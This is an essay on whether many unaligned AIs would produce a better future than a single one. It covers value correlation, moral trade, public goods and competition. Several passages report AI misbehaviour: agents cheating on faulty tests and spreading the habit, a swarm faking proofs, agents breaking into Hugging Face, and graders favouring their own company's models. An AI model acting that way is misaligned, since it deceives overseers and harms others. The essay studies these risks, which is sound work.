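Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that when we are uncertain, unbounded views should usually carry more weight than bounded ones, because on the most plausible ways of comparing them, more is at stake if the unbounded view is true. But the two futures tie on a linear view, so giving that view more weight doesn't favour either future. Someone torn between a linear view and a concave one should therefore lean towards many AIs, provided the tie is exact.

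Conflict among the AIs would probably waste some resources. Suppose it wastes a tenth of everyone's. The population is then worth 0.09 on the linear view and 0.30 with f(s) = √s, while the single AI is worth 0.10 on both. If both views are equally likely to be true, the single AI has the higher expected value when the linear view's stakes are weighted more than twenty times as heavily as the concave view's. The stakes could be so much larger on an unbounded view that the weight could easily exceed twenty, so even small losses from conflict could make the single AI the better outcome.

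### Equal, independent and fixed shares

The calculation also assumes that the good AIs keep a constant tenth of the power. Trade could let them achieve more with that share, and competition could shrink or increase it.

The assumption that each AI's values are drawn independently matters even more. If companies train most AIs on similar data with similar methods, the AIs' values may be good or bad together. In the extreme case, all the AIs have the same values, so a thousand of them offer the same one-in-ten odds as one.

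## Would many AI agents really have different values?

A thousand AI agents give a thousand chances of good values only if their values differ. The agents are often copies of one model. Even agents from different companies have learned from much of the same text by similar methods, and agents that work together can pick up habits from one another. Statisticians can calculate how many independent agents a group of similar agents is equivalent to, and the number is often very small.

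### Counting independent draws

Suppose again that each AI has a 10 per cent chance of having good values. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two AIs having good values. It is 0 if knowing whether one AI has good values doesn't help predict whether another does, and 1 if the two always have good values or bad values together. With ρ = 0.3, learning that one AI has good values raises the chance that another does from 10 to 37 per cent.

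If the AIs are independent, the share of good ones has a variance of p(1 − p)/N, where N is the number of AIs and p is each one's chance of being good. The variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. Correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, because each AI now varies partly in step with the N − 1 others. Dividing N by this factor gives the number of independent AIs that would produce the same variance:

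effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the formula in this way to calculate how many independent votes a team of AI agents is equivalent to. For 1,000 AIs with ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1 + 999 × 0.3 = 300.7, so the effective number is about 3.3. Adding another million AIs would barely raise this number, because it can never exceed 1/ρ.

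| Correlation | 10 AIs | 100 AIs | 1,000 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| ρ = 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Correlation doesn't change the expected share of good AIs, which is still a tenth, so it makes no difference on a linear view. On other views, it brings the expected value of a large population closer to that of a single AI. For example, if value is the square of the share controlled by good AIs, the expected value is 0.10 for one AI, 0.01 for a thousand independent AIs, and 0.037 for a thousand AIs with ρ = 0.3.

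The effective number doesn't fully determine humanity's chance of survival, because that chance can differ between populations with the same correlation. Suppose humanity survives if at least a twentieth of the AIs are good. If the AIs form three equal camps, with identical values within each camp and independent values between camps, the average correlation is about a third and humanity has a 27 per cent chance of surviving. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), which applies the formula to majority votes, describes another structure, in which all the agents sometimes copy a single draw and otherwise draw independently. If they copy a third of the time, the correlation is again a third, but humanity's chance is 70 per cent.

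A world where a few companies build most of the AIs looks more like the world with camps. If five companies have equal shares of power and their models' values have a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is about 2.3, however many copies each company runs.

### How alike are models from different companies?

This calculation depends on how correlated different AIs are in whether their ultimate goals are good or bad. Nobody has measured that correlation, but researchers have measured how similar models are in their mistakes, preferences and moral judgments.

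The strongest evidence is that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. It looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because any two accurate models will agree on right answers. On one set, where 71 models answered about 14,000 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even across companies and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, in a study of 130 models that adjusted for accuracy and compared each model only with those of other developers.

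*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and an error meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the number above about 2.6. The same measure for human annotators was 5.8.

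Shared mistakes don't imply shared goals, so studies of preferences are more relevant. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), models chose between pairs of outcomes, and researchers used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. These estimates were more similar among more capable models, even across model families. The paper suggests this is because the models learned from overlapping text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) adds similar architectures and overlapping fine-tuning methods as reasons for models to converge.

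Models can state a choice without having to act on it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models from 10 providers begin whatever task they picked. The models ranked types of question in much the same order, with a median rank correlation of about 0.79, and all 20 tended to avoid giving ethical judgments and recommending products. They agreed less about longer tasks drawn from real occupations, where the correlations were around 0.5 to 0.6, though for several pairs of models they were close to zero or slightly negative.

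Models from different companies also tend to give the same moral verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral cases to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models agreed with one another 91 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the human annotators. The models also cited more similar principles than the humans did.

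But people whose ultimate values differ greatly can still agree on 88 per cent of everyday cases. In the earlier example of the two villages, a total utilitarian and an average utilitarian chose identical policies until they had the power to create people. AIs that agree about broken promises could likewise want to use a galaxy in very different ways, so these studies probably overstate how alike the AIs' futures would be. If value fragility holds, however, all of those futures could be nearly worthless despite their differences.

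The measurements of similarity between models are also less reliable than they look. Jiang and colleagues (2025) claimed that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind", with strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the original study had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to be less alike. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt still passed the original threshold for similarity. They concluded that the published evidence doesn't establish the claim, although some excess similarity remained.

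Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five kinds of prompt to ask eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. About 88 per cent of the variance that distinguished one model from another depended on the kind of prompt. A study that uses only one kind of prompt could therefore make two models look more alike, or more different, than they are.

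### What could pull values apart?

Companies train their models differently, and the differences show most clearly when values conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) tested twelve models from four companies on over 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two reasonable principles. In one, a user wanted a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing would halve its costs. The models diverged widely on more than 70,000 of the requests. Anthropic's models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Google's stressed emotional depth, and those of OpenAI and xAI favoured efficiency. The study deliberately used hard cases, so these figures exaggerate how often the models differ in ordinary use, but hard cases are a better guide to what an AI would do with real power.

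Misbehaviour varies even more. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that includes threats to an agent's goals, found signs of misalignment in 62 per cent of cases on average for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and almost none for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models from three companies wrote strategies for games in which each player gains by taking more than a fair share. Groups' total payoffs differed substantially depending on which company's strategies they used. Given these results, the correlation between companies is unlikely to be close to 1.

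Values could also diverge after deployment. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's deployment setting shifts its preferences far more than rewording the question does. The broad ranking of outcomes stayed mostly stable, but the rates at which models would trade one outcome for another changed by large factors. An agent that kept its memories for years might drift much further from other copies of the same model.

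Having different owners would add less variety to the agents' values here than it would if the agents did what their owners wanted. The comparison assumes that alignment has failed, so the agents' ultimate goals aren't the ones their owners tried to give them. Owners would add variety only by accident, for example if their instructions and further training had a lasting effect on what the agents want.

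Some differences between AIs are only differences in loyalty. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes tests in which models acting as graders favoured work labelled as coming from their own company's models. The models' opinions of which company's AI was more capable didn't seem to fully explain this. Two AIs that each wanted their own kind to prosper would be rivals, but someone who saw no value in either kind prospering would gain nothing from having both instead of one.

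### When agents copy one another

Agents that start out different can still become alike by working together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. The rate was 94 per cent among agents that could see the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, and 4 per cent among those that saw only honest work.

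An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who saw them also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without warnings.

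This is strong evidence that contact between agents can change their conduct, but much weaker evidence that it changes their values. Of the agents who had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, while 32 per cent of the others cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Most of the experiments also used a single OpenAI model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat would have lasting effects if it entered a shared memory or a training set, which are the routes by which contagion could make agents' values more alike.

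Mixing different models may not prevent this convergence. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied agents that worked together to write code, screen job applicants and review scientific papers. The agents came to behave more alike as they interacted, and teams built from several models faced the same risks as teams built from one.

Dissent can survive, though. The technology site tbreak describes a swarm of 100 agents in which a way of faking proofs spread through a shared library, and the swarm got through the last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents resisted by exposing fakes, warning others or refusing to take part, but they could not stop the rest.

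In July 2026 many OpenAI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the participating agents may already have been inclined to misbehave.

### When many copies are one actor

Copies that share goals as well as habits may be better thought of as a single agent. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) makes this argument about brain emulations like those in Hanson's work. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

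The group's main advantage is that its emulations would not resist being deleted. It could save an emulation at its most rested and alert, copy that saved state for each short job, and erase the copy afterwards. It could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the others. Emulations that cared about their own survival would refuse this treatment, and in a competitive market they might be unable to afford the computers they needed to exist.

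The same method keeps values from drifting. Copies normally diverge as their experiences differ, but a superorganism can replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state before that happens. Current language models are similar in that each new conversation starts from the same stored weights. This may be why the cheating habit mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over in Vaid's experiment.

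Shulman suggests that even a selfish founder might create such a group. If an emulation cares equally about two future copies of itself, it does best by its own standards when the copies care equally about each other, so it has a reason to train them to do so before they separate.

Shulman imagines a surprise attack that would destroy an enemy but provoke retaliation that wiped out 90 per cent of the attacker's population. This would be a catastrophe for a population of self-interested individuals, but a superorganism could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and quickly replace its lost members. It would regard the loss as routine, so its population would be a poor guide to how it would behave in a war.

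Copies that each want resources for themselves would be rivals instead, as in the earlier example of paying AIs not to rebel. But they would still count as a single draw in the calculation of how likely the AIs are to have good values. So a population of selfish copies could have all the conflict of a multipolar world without the variety of values that was supposed to make up for it. Conversely, groups with different values might agree to merge and act as a single agent with several goals.

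## What could trade between AIs with different values achieve?

If value is proportional to resources, dividing power among many AIs gains nothing when each AI only uses its own share, because a tenth of the galaxies controlled by AIs with good goals is worth the same as a one-in-ten chance that such AIs control all of them. Trade could make the divided future better. If most AIs cared little about distant galaxies, the few with good goals could get those galaxies in exchange for little and end up with far more than their original share.

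### How people who disagree can trade

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Paul accepts a small inconvenience in return for several hundred dollars a year going to the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering with a modest donation. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

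Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade made possible by the parties' different moral views. Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade this way. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would roughly cancel out, so both do better by giving the money to Oxfam, a charity they both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's lobbyists are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca would then value the two campaign donations together as much as a single $500 donation to her side, so she should accept if a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar to her lobbyists.

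The same reasoning applies even if an unaligned AI's goal is not a moral view. Suppose one AI wants to cover planets with forests and another wants to calculate digits of pi. The first needs rocky planets at the right distance from a star, while the second can build computers from almost any matter. Both gain if the forest AI takes the suitable planets and gives up everything else.

Ord sees lack of trust as the main practical obstacle. Paul has to believe that Victoria is making her donations, which she could prove with receipts. He also has to believe that she wouldn't have made them anyway, and no contract can establish that. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025) reports survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans. Large majorities were open to moral trade, but credibility was again the main practical worry.

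Advanced AIs might be much better than people at proving that they have kept a bargain. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought expects superintelligence to allow iron-clad contracts and to make negotiation take very little effort. It could still be hard for an AI to prove what it would have done without the deal. Ord describes a man who doesn't care about animals and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. An AI that could rewrite its own goals might do something similar on a much larger scale.

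### Partial agreement plus trade

*Convergence and Compromise* assumes that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one. Most of those in power might come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. If only some did, they could trade with everyone else. A good future could also conceivably come about without anyone aiming at it. Forethought thinks partial agreement combined with trade is the most likely way to reach a very good future, though far from certain.

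If most powerholders want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and a small minority are total utilitarians, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. Groups can also trade if they differ in patience or attitude to risk. For example, a group that cares most about people alive now could sell its claims on the distant future to a more patient group. Some value systems are also *resource-compatible*, meaning that their holders can all get most of what they want from the same resources. People who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom could agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

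MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1 per cent of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. In a summary of the essay, he treats trade as a good reason for optimism, at least if we set aside the risk of vast suffering. He also warns that groups could use threats to extort resources from one another, which might destroy much of the value that trade creates.

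### A few good agents among many easygoing ones

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models this kind of trade with three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas", a Buddhist term for those who devote themselves to helping others, want to fill the universe with flourishing beings. "Rivals" also want as many galaxies as they can get, but for something that bodhisattvas consider nearly worthless, such as copies of themselves or untouched space. The easygoers described earlier mostly care about the Milky Way.

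An auction divides up space. The easygoers bid up prices in and near the Milky Way, so distant galaxies stay cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals buy them. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, and the average wealth of the two groups is equal, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value. If there are no bodhisattvas or rivals, it achieves approximately none.

Let p be the chance that a given powerholder is a bodhisattva and q the chance that it is a rival. With N powerholders, the chance that at least one of them wants the distant galaxies is 1 − (1 − p − q)^N. On average, a fraction p/(p + q) of those who want them are bodhisattvas. Multiplying the two gives:

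expected value = p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

If one in 10,000 powerholders is a bodhisattva and another one in 10,000 is a rival, the expected value is 0.0001 with a single powerholder and about 0.43 with 10,000. Beyond about 100,000 powerholders it stays at 0.5, because the bodhisattvas can expect half the distant galaxies however many more powerholders there are.

The gain from trade comes entirely from the easygoers. Without them, p and q would add up to 1, and the formula would give p for any number of powerholders, the same tie as before. In the earlier thought experiment, a tenth of the AIs had good values, and a large population of AIs was worth 0.10 to a total utilitarian. If another tenth were rivals and the remaining 80 per cent were easygoers, trade would raise that to 0.50.

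The model gives a world without bodhisattvas a score of zero, even if the easygoers make the Milky Way a delightful place to live. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session, Moorhouse warns against thinking such worlds are barren. A future worth a tiny fraction of the best one could still contain far more joy than the world does today.

Forethought estimates, very roughly, that between one in a million and one in four living humans are bodhisattvas. The range comes from multiplying the shares of people who have a strong commitment to doing the most good (0.1 to 50 per cent), a good way of reflecting on morality (10 to 50 per cent of those), and the right moral intuitions to start from (1 to 100 per cent of those). Forethought expects rivals to be about as common, since both types care about distant galaxies.

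Adding powerholders also raises the risk that one is a destroyer, who might start a wasteful race into space or set off a physical catastrophe that spreads through the universe. If a fraction d of powerholders are destroyers, the future has value only if there are no destroyers and at least one bodhisattva or rival. The term in square brackets becomes (1 − d)^N − (1 − d − p − q)^N. The table gives the expected value when one powerholder in 10,000 is a bodhisattva.

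| Powerholders | Rivals 1 in 10,000, no destroyers | Rivals 1 in 10,000, destroyers 1 in 100,000 | Rivals 1 in 10, no destroyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.090 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.0010 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.00002 | 0.0010 |

If destroyers occur at a rate of one in 100,000, the best number of powerholders is about 15,000. A smaller group will probably lack a bodhisattva, and a much larger one will probably include a destroyer. Forethought guesses that the rate of destroyers lies between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million. When the results are averaged over that range, adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000 and does harm after that.

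### When most agents want the distant galaxies

If rivals are common, as in the last column of the table, trade raises the expected value only tenfold, to a thousandth of what is possible. *Convergence and Compromise* points towards this case. Forethought guesses there that if one in N powerholders has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about ten in N of those with linear preferences. This implies that about a tenth of all powerholders have linear preferences, as in the last column, whereas the first column assumes only one in 5,000.

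Linear preferences could become more common as agents get richer. Once wealthy agents have met the wants that take only a modest share of resources, they will spend the rest on wants that have no limit, which need not be altruistic. Linear preferences could be even more common among unaligned AIs. An AI that would be content with a little has less reason to risk seizing power, so the AIs that do seize it may mostly be those with unlimited wants.

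Two agents with linear values can find it hard to trade even if their values look alike. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Annie would probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with Bob, because nobody can devote the same act of worship to both gods. A paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer would have the same problem, since both want the same metal.

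Linear agents can still gain by avoiding a fight. Tomasik (2013) points out in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents competing for power may do better on average by compromising than by fighting for everything. Suppose two equally strong AIs could fight a war that destroyed a tenth of all resources. Each could expect 45% of the original resources from the war, compared with 50% from a peaceful split. But the split only prevents a loss, so a total utilitarian would still see no advantage over a single AI drawn from the same pool.

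Pelc argues that moral trade can never make disagreement better than agreement. Someone who likes raspberries benefits from a neighbour who prefers blueberries, because they can swap. But someone who thinks eating meat is wrong would rather everyone agreed than have to pay people to stop. Trade only narrows the gap between moral views. It works best when each person has a "pet issue" that others don't mind giving way on, and poorly when all disagreements fall along one axis, as in polarized politics. To an outside judge, agreement is only valuable if it is agreement on something good, so Pelc's argument isn't an argument for a single optimizer.

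### Paying together for what everyone values a little

Trade can also help when no agent puts good goals first, if the agents share a weaker concern for them. A public good, such as street lighting, benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Christiano uses the term *moral public good* for something that many people value for moral reasons but nobody values enough to fund alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the idea to the far future.

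Suppose each of N agents gets 1 unit of value from every unit of resources it spends on its private goal. It also gets m, a number below 1, from every unit that anyone spends on a shared good. If only one agent moves a unit from its private goal to the shared good, it loses 1 and gains m. If all N agents do this, each loses 1 and gains m × N, so every agent benefits when N is greater than 1/m.

With 1,000 agents and m = 0.01, each agent gives up 1 and gets back 10. A single AI with the same preferences would put nothing into the shared good, because it has nobody to trade with. The gain is also much larger than two linear agents could get by trading private goals. If each controls one galaxy, then at best both galaxies serve each agent's goal almost perfectly, which doubles what it had. Forethought guesses that m lies between one in a million and one, so adding agents would help up to about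 a million of them.

But every agent would do better still if the other 999 contributed and it didn't. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes this incentive, but then a single refusal prevents the deal. Forethought also models a contract that takes effect once 900 of the 1,000 agents have signed. Each signatory then gains 9 units and contributes 1, while an agent that didn't sign gains 9 and contributes nothing. One stable outcome is that nobody signs. In another, each agent signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time.

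Larger populations don't always solve the problem. If 100 million agents each give the shared good a weight of 0.001, a contract of this kind succeeds 99 per cent of the time. With a weight of 0.00001, it almost never succeeds, even though each signatory would gain about 900 units for every unit it contributed.

Agents that can edit their own minds could also free-ride in a new way. An AI that cares about the shared good could delete that concern so that nobody would expect it to contribute, knowing that the others would still provide the good. If they all did this, nobody would be left to contribute.

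Governments deal with free riding by taxing people, and Forethought considers this the most promising solution for the far future too. It favours spreading power widely but keeping the number of governments small. AIs could use taxation only if they gave a common authority the power to collect from them all. A single authority covering the whole world would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though its members had many different goals. The case for joint funding therefore supports having many value systems under one enforceable agreement, but gives little support to a world of fully independent AIs.

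Many AIs that can't coordinate may fund less of the shared good than a single AI would. Suppose an agent's satisfaction is √x + 0.1√g, where x is what it spends on its private goal and g is what all agents together spend on the shared good. A single AI with all the resources would put about 1 per cent of them into the shared good, because extra private spending adds less and less to its satisfaction. A hundred AIs with equal shares of the same resources would together put in about 0.01 per cent if they couldn't coordinate, because each has less to spend and so gains more from extra private spending. If they could coordinate, they would put in half.

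These results depend on the agents' preferences. If a fixed amount of resources completely satisfies an agent's private wants, a single AI can end up spending more on the shared good than a coordinated group, because it has only one set of private wants to satisfy. Coordination makes no difference to agents that always spend the same fraction of their resources on shared goods, which is roughly how people treat charity today.

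A single AI might not need trading partners on Earth. Under what Forethought calls evidential cooperation in large worlds, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere in a vast universe will choose. If it spends resources on something they all value, it can expect them to do the same, and it can't free-ride because their choices are correlated with its own. This would largely remove the advantage of having many AIs. But it works only if the AI accepts a contested theory of rational choice and believes that many agents reason as it does and share its weaker concerns.

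The results of trade can only be as good as the concern the agents share. Forethought mentions people who jointly pay for excessive punishment, which is harmful, or for leaving large parts of space empty, which is worth nothing. Agents may also prefer to cooperate in smaller groups. A nationalist who values the national good a hundred times as much as a universal one would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots on the national good than with all ten billion people on the universal one.

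### Would disagreement improve the AIs' values?

The discussion so far has assumed that the agents' values stay fixed, but Forethought also suggests that people who share power could argue one another out of mistakes. They can disagree as equals, whereas a dictator may be surrounded by flatterers. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred.

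A rare value system might also contain an insight that others would accept if someone with enough resources developed the case for it. The more powerholders there are, the more likely it is that one of them will do this. Adding more stops helping once the group probably includes a "superreflector", someone who would have AIs build the best case for every known value system and invent millions of new ones. Forethought guesses that between one in ten and one in 10,000 people would be superreflectors.

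These benefits depend on agents wanting to get their values right. *Convergence and Compromise* distinguishes wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, from being attached to particular things one happens to think best. A paperclip maximizer doesn't want to find out whether paperclips are worth making, and it has good reason to stop others from changing its goal. Contact between agents can also make them worse, as when cheating spread among Vaid's agents.

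Reflection may not bring agents' values closer together either. Forethought compares reflecting agents to two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions, and who are still close after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. AIs whose values drifted apart this way would have more to trade, but their values wouldn't necessarily get better.

### Do the models fit unaligned AIs?

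Forethought built its models for human powerholders and assumes that they differ as much as two randomly chosen living people. It warns that people who seize power together would be much more alike. Copies of a few AI models could be more alike still. If 10,000 AIs came from five models and all copies of a model had the same goal, there would be only five independent chances of getting a bodhisattva. If each model had a one in 10,000 chance of being a bodhisattva and the same chance of being a rival, the expected value would be 0.0005, compared with 0.43 if all 10,000 AIs had independent goals.

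The same grouping would make joint funding much harder. Suppose 10,000 AIs form five camps of 2,000, and each AI gives a weight of 1 to its camp's goal and m to a good that all the camps share. If each camp funds its own goal, an AI gains 2,000 for every unit it contributes. If all five fund the shared good, it gains 10,000 × m. Funding the shared good is therefore better for each AI only if m is above 0.2. If all 10,000 AIs had different private goals, m would only need to be above 0.0001.

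A more basic problem is that none of the AIs might want what is good, in which case p is zero and the first model gives zero however many AIs there are. Ord admits that moral trade is not guaranteed to improve the world, since it only makes things better by the traders' own standards. He still expects it to do good, partly because people's moral views probably at least cluster near the correct one, if there is one. That is a reasonable hope about people, but unaligned AIs might have goals nowhere near the correct moral view.

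A good future could also be a by-product of other goals. Nearly any ambitious AI would acquire knowledge and build complex systems, and these might be valuable in themselves. Forethought doubts that this would be enough, because by-products fall far short of what deliberate effort could achieve. Greenblatt made a similar argument about good experiences.

Forethought gives a better reason to think that p might be above zero. It argues that if only a narrow range of futures is close to the best, shared human preferences are too vague to lead different people to the same narrow target. Something else would have to draw them there, such as better arguments for the correct view or something in the nature of good experiences, and that might draw AIs there too. Forethought therefore finds it hard to defend the common belief that humans would converge on the same values after enough reflection and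 AIs wouldn't. Either hardly anyone would converge, including humans, or many kinds of mind would. Even if many kinds did, an AI could come to know the correct moral view and not care about it, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows.

Many unaligned AIs have their clearest advantage over a single one if training gives all of them a slight concern for something good, such as other minds living well. If each AI gives this concern 0.001 times the weight of its private goal, and the value of that goal grows in proportion to the resources spent on it, a single AI would spend nothing on good lives. But ten thousand AIs with different private goals, under an authority that could tax them, would each gain tenfold by funding good lives together instead of their own goals, so they could end up spending nearly everything on good lives.

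## Would competition between AIs eliminate good values?

The calculations so far assume that each AI has a fixed share of the power. But if AIs compete for long enough, the fastest-growing ones will own most of the resources, and an agent that spends anything on what it values will probably grow a little more slowly than one that spends nothing. An agent that cares about good lives could then be left with nothing to trade for them or help fund them. Several writers have concluded that competition would remove whatever made the future worth having. Others reply that competition produced the things people value in the first place.

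### Bostrom's two bleak futures

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two futures in which evolution keeps producing more complex and more intelligent beings while everything people care about disappears. Bostrom had brain emulations in mind, but both futures also apply to AIs.

In one possible future, minds learn to split off some of their abilities and rent others. An emulation might rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts and another module to make its personal decisions. Emulations that do everything themselves lose ground to those that outsource. Eventually there may be no whole minds left, only modules and huge colonies of modules. If none of these is conscious, the society could be immensely rich with nobody to enjoy it. Bostrom accepts that abilities might work best in bundles about the size of a human mind, but sees no strong reason to expect it. It is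 disputed whether consciousness would be a handicap.

In the other future, minds stay conscious, but the ones that compete best do endless dull work. Humour, friendship and art vanish because they don't help anyone compete.

Living standards have risen enormously under competition over the past two centuries, which seems to count against both stories. Bostrom answers that humans are currently out of evolutionary equilibrium. Most people have far fewer children than they could, and children take about fifteen years to mature, so economies have grown faster than populations. Neither constraint applies to software. A population of copies could double in days, much faster than even a civilization expanding at the speed of light could gain territory. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until agents could barely afford to run.

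A more interesting reply is that evolution often rewards extravagance. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a fit bird can survive with, so it is a reliable signal of fitness. Play, poetry or even consciousness might survive for the same reason. Bostrom doubts this, because many natural displays exist to attract mates, which software doesn't need. Advanced agents could also hire an auditor to inspect them directly, just as lenders check borrowers' bank statements instead of judging their wealth by their watches. And some extravagant displays have no value in themselves, as when rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth at potlatch ceremonies.

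### Richer, but with a shrinking share

An agent can be outcompeted the way species usually are, by running out of resources and dying. Bostrom points out that an agent can also be outcompeted while it survives, and even prospers, if its share of the world's wealth falls towards zero.

Suppose two lineages of AIs start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent each period. The other spends a little on what it values and grows by 9.9 per cent. The slower lineage holds about 29 per cent of the total after 1,000 periods and 1 per cent after 5,000, although its wealth has grown in every period. Someone who thinks extra resources add less and less value might not mind, but if value is proportional to resources, the loss is enormous. Bostrom compares the faster growers to a fire that consumes resources others would have used for something better.

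Growth like this couldn't continue for 5,000 periods. In 1,000 periods, 10 per cent growth multiplies wealth by about 10⁴¹, but the reachable universe has only about 2 × 10²¹ stars, assuming 20 billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each. If two lineages start with one star each and grow by 10 and 9.9 per cent per period, they will take every star in about 510 periods, and the slower one will end up with 39 per cent of them. If the slower one grows by 9 per cent instead, it will end up with less than 1 per cent. So a small handicap may do little harm if the race is short and nobody can seize territory afterwards.

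On a linear view, the two futures have equal expected value if good AIs grow as fast as the others, but even a small handicap makes the single AI better. Suppose good AIs start with a tenth of the resources and the others grow at 10 per cent. If the good AIs grow at 9.9 per cent, they end up with about 6.5 per cent of the stars, and if they grow at 9 per cent, they end up with about 0.1 per cent. A single AI with a one-in-ten chance of being good still has an expected share of 10 per cent, because it has no rivals to fall behind. If the value of the future is instead the square root of the good AIs' share, the population is worth 0.26 with the smaller handicap and 0.03 with the larger one, compared with 0.10 for the single AI. A large enough handicap therefore makes the single AI better on a concave view too.

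### Could good agents copy their rivals?

The slower lineage falls behind because it spends resources on what it values while it is still competing. It could instead reinvest everything, keep pace with its rival, and spend on what it values only once there is nothing left to compete for.

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) sets out the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous strategy to gain about as much. In Christiano's example, unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the resources and humans control the rest. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI does, and humans keep 99 per cent. The same reasoning applies to AIs with good goals among AIs with bad ones. If it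 is right, good AIs that start with a tenth of the power can expect to keep a tenth.

Carlsmith's talk on whether goodness can compete gives the example of a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximizer. They fight, bargain and expand in the same way, and differ only at the end, when the utilitarian builds happy minds and the maximizer builds paperclips.

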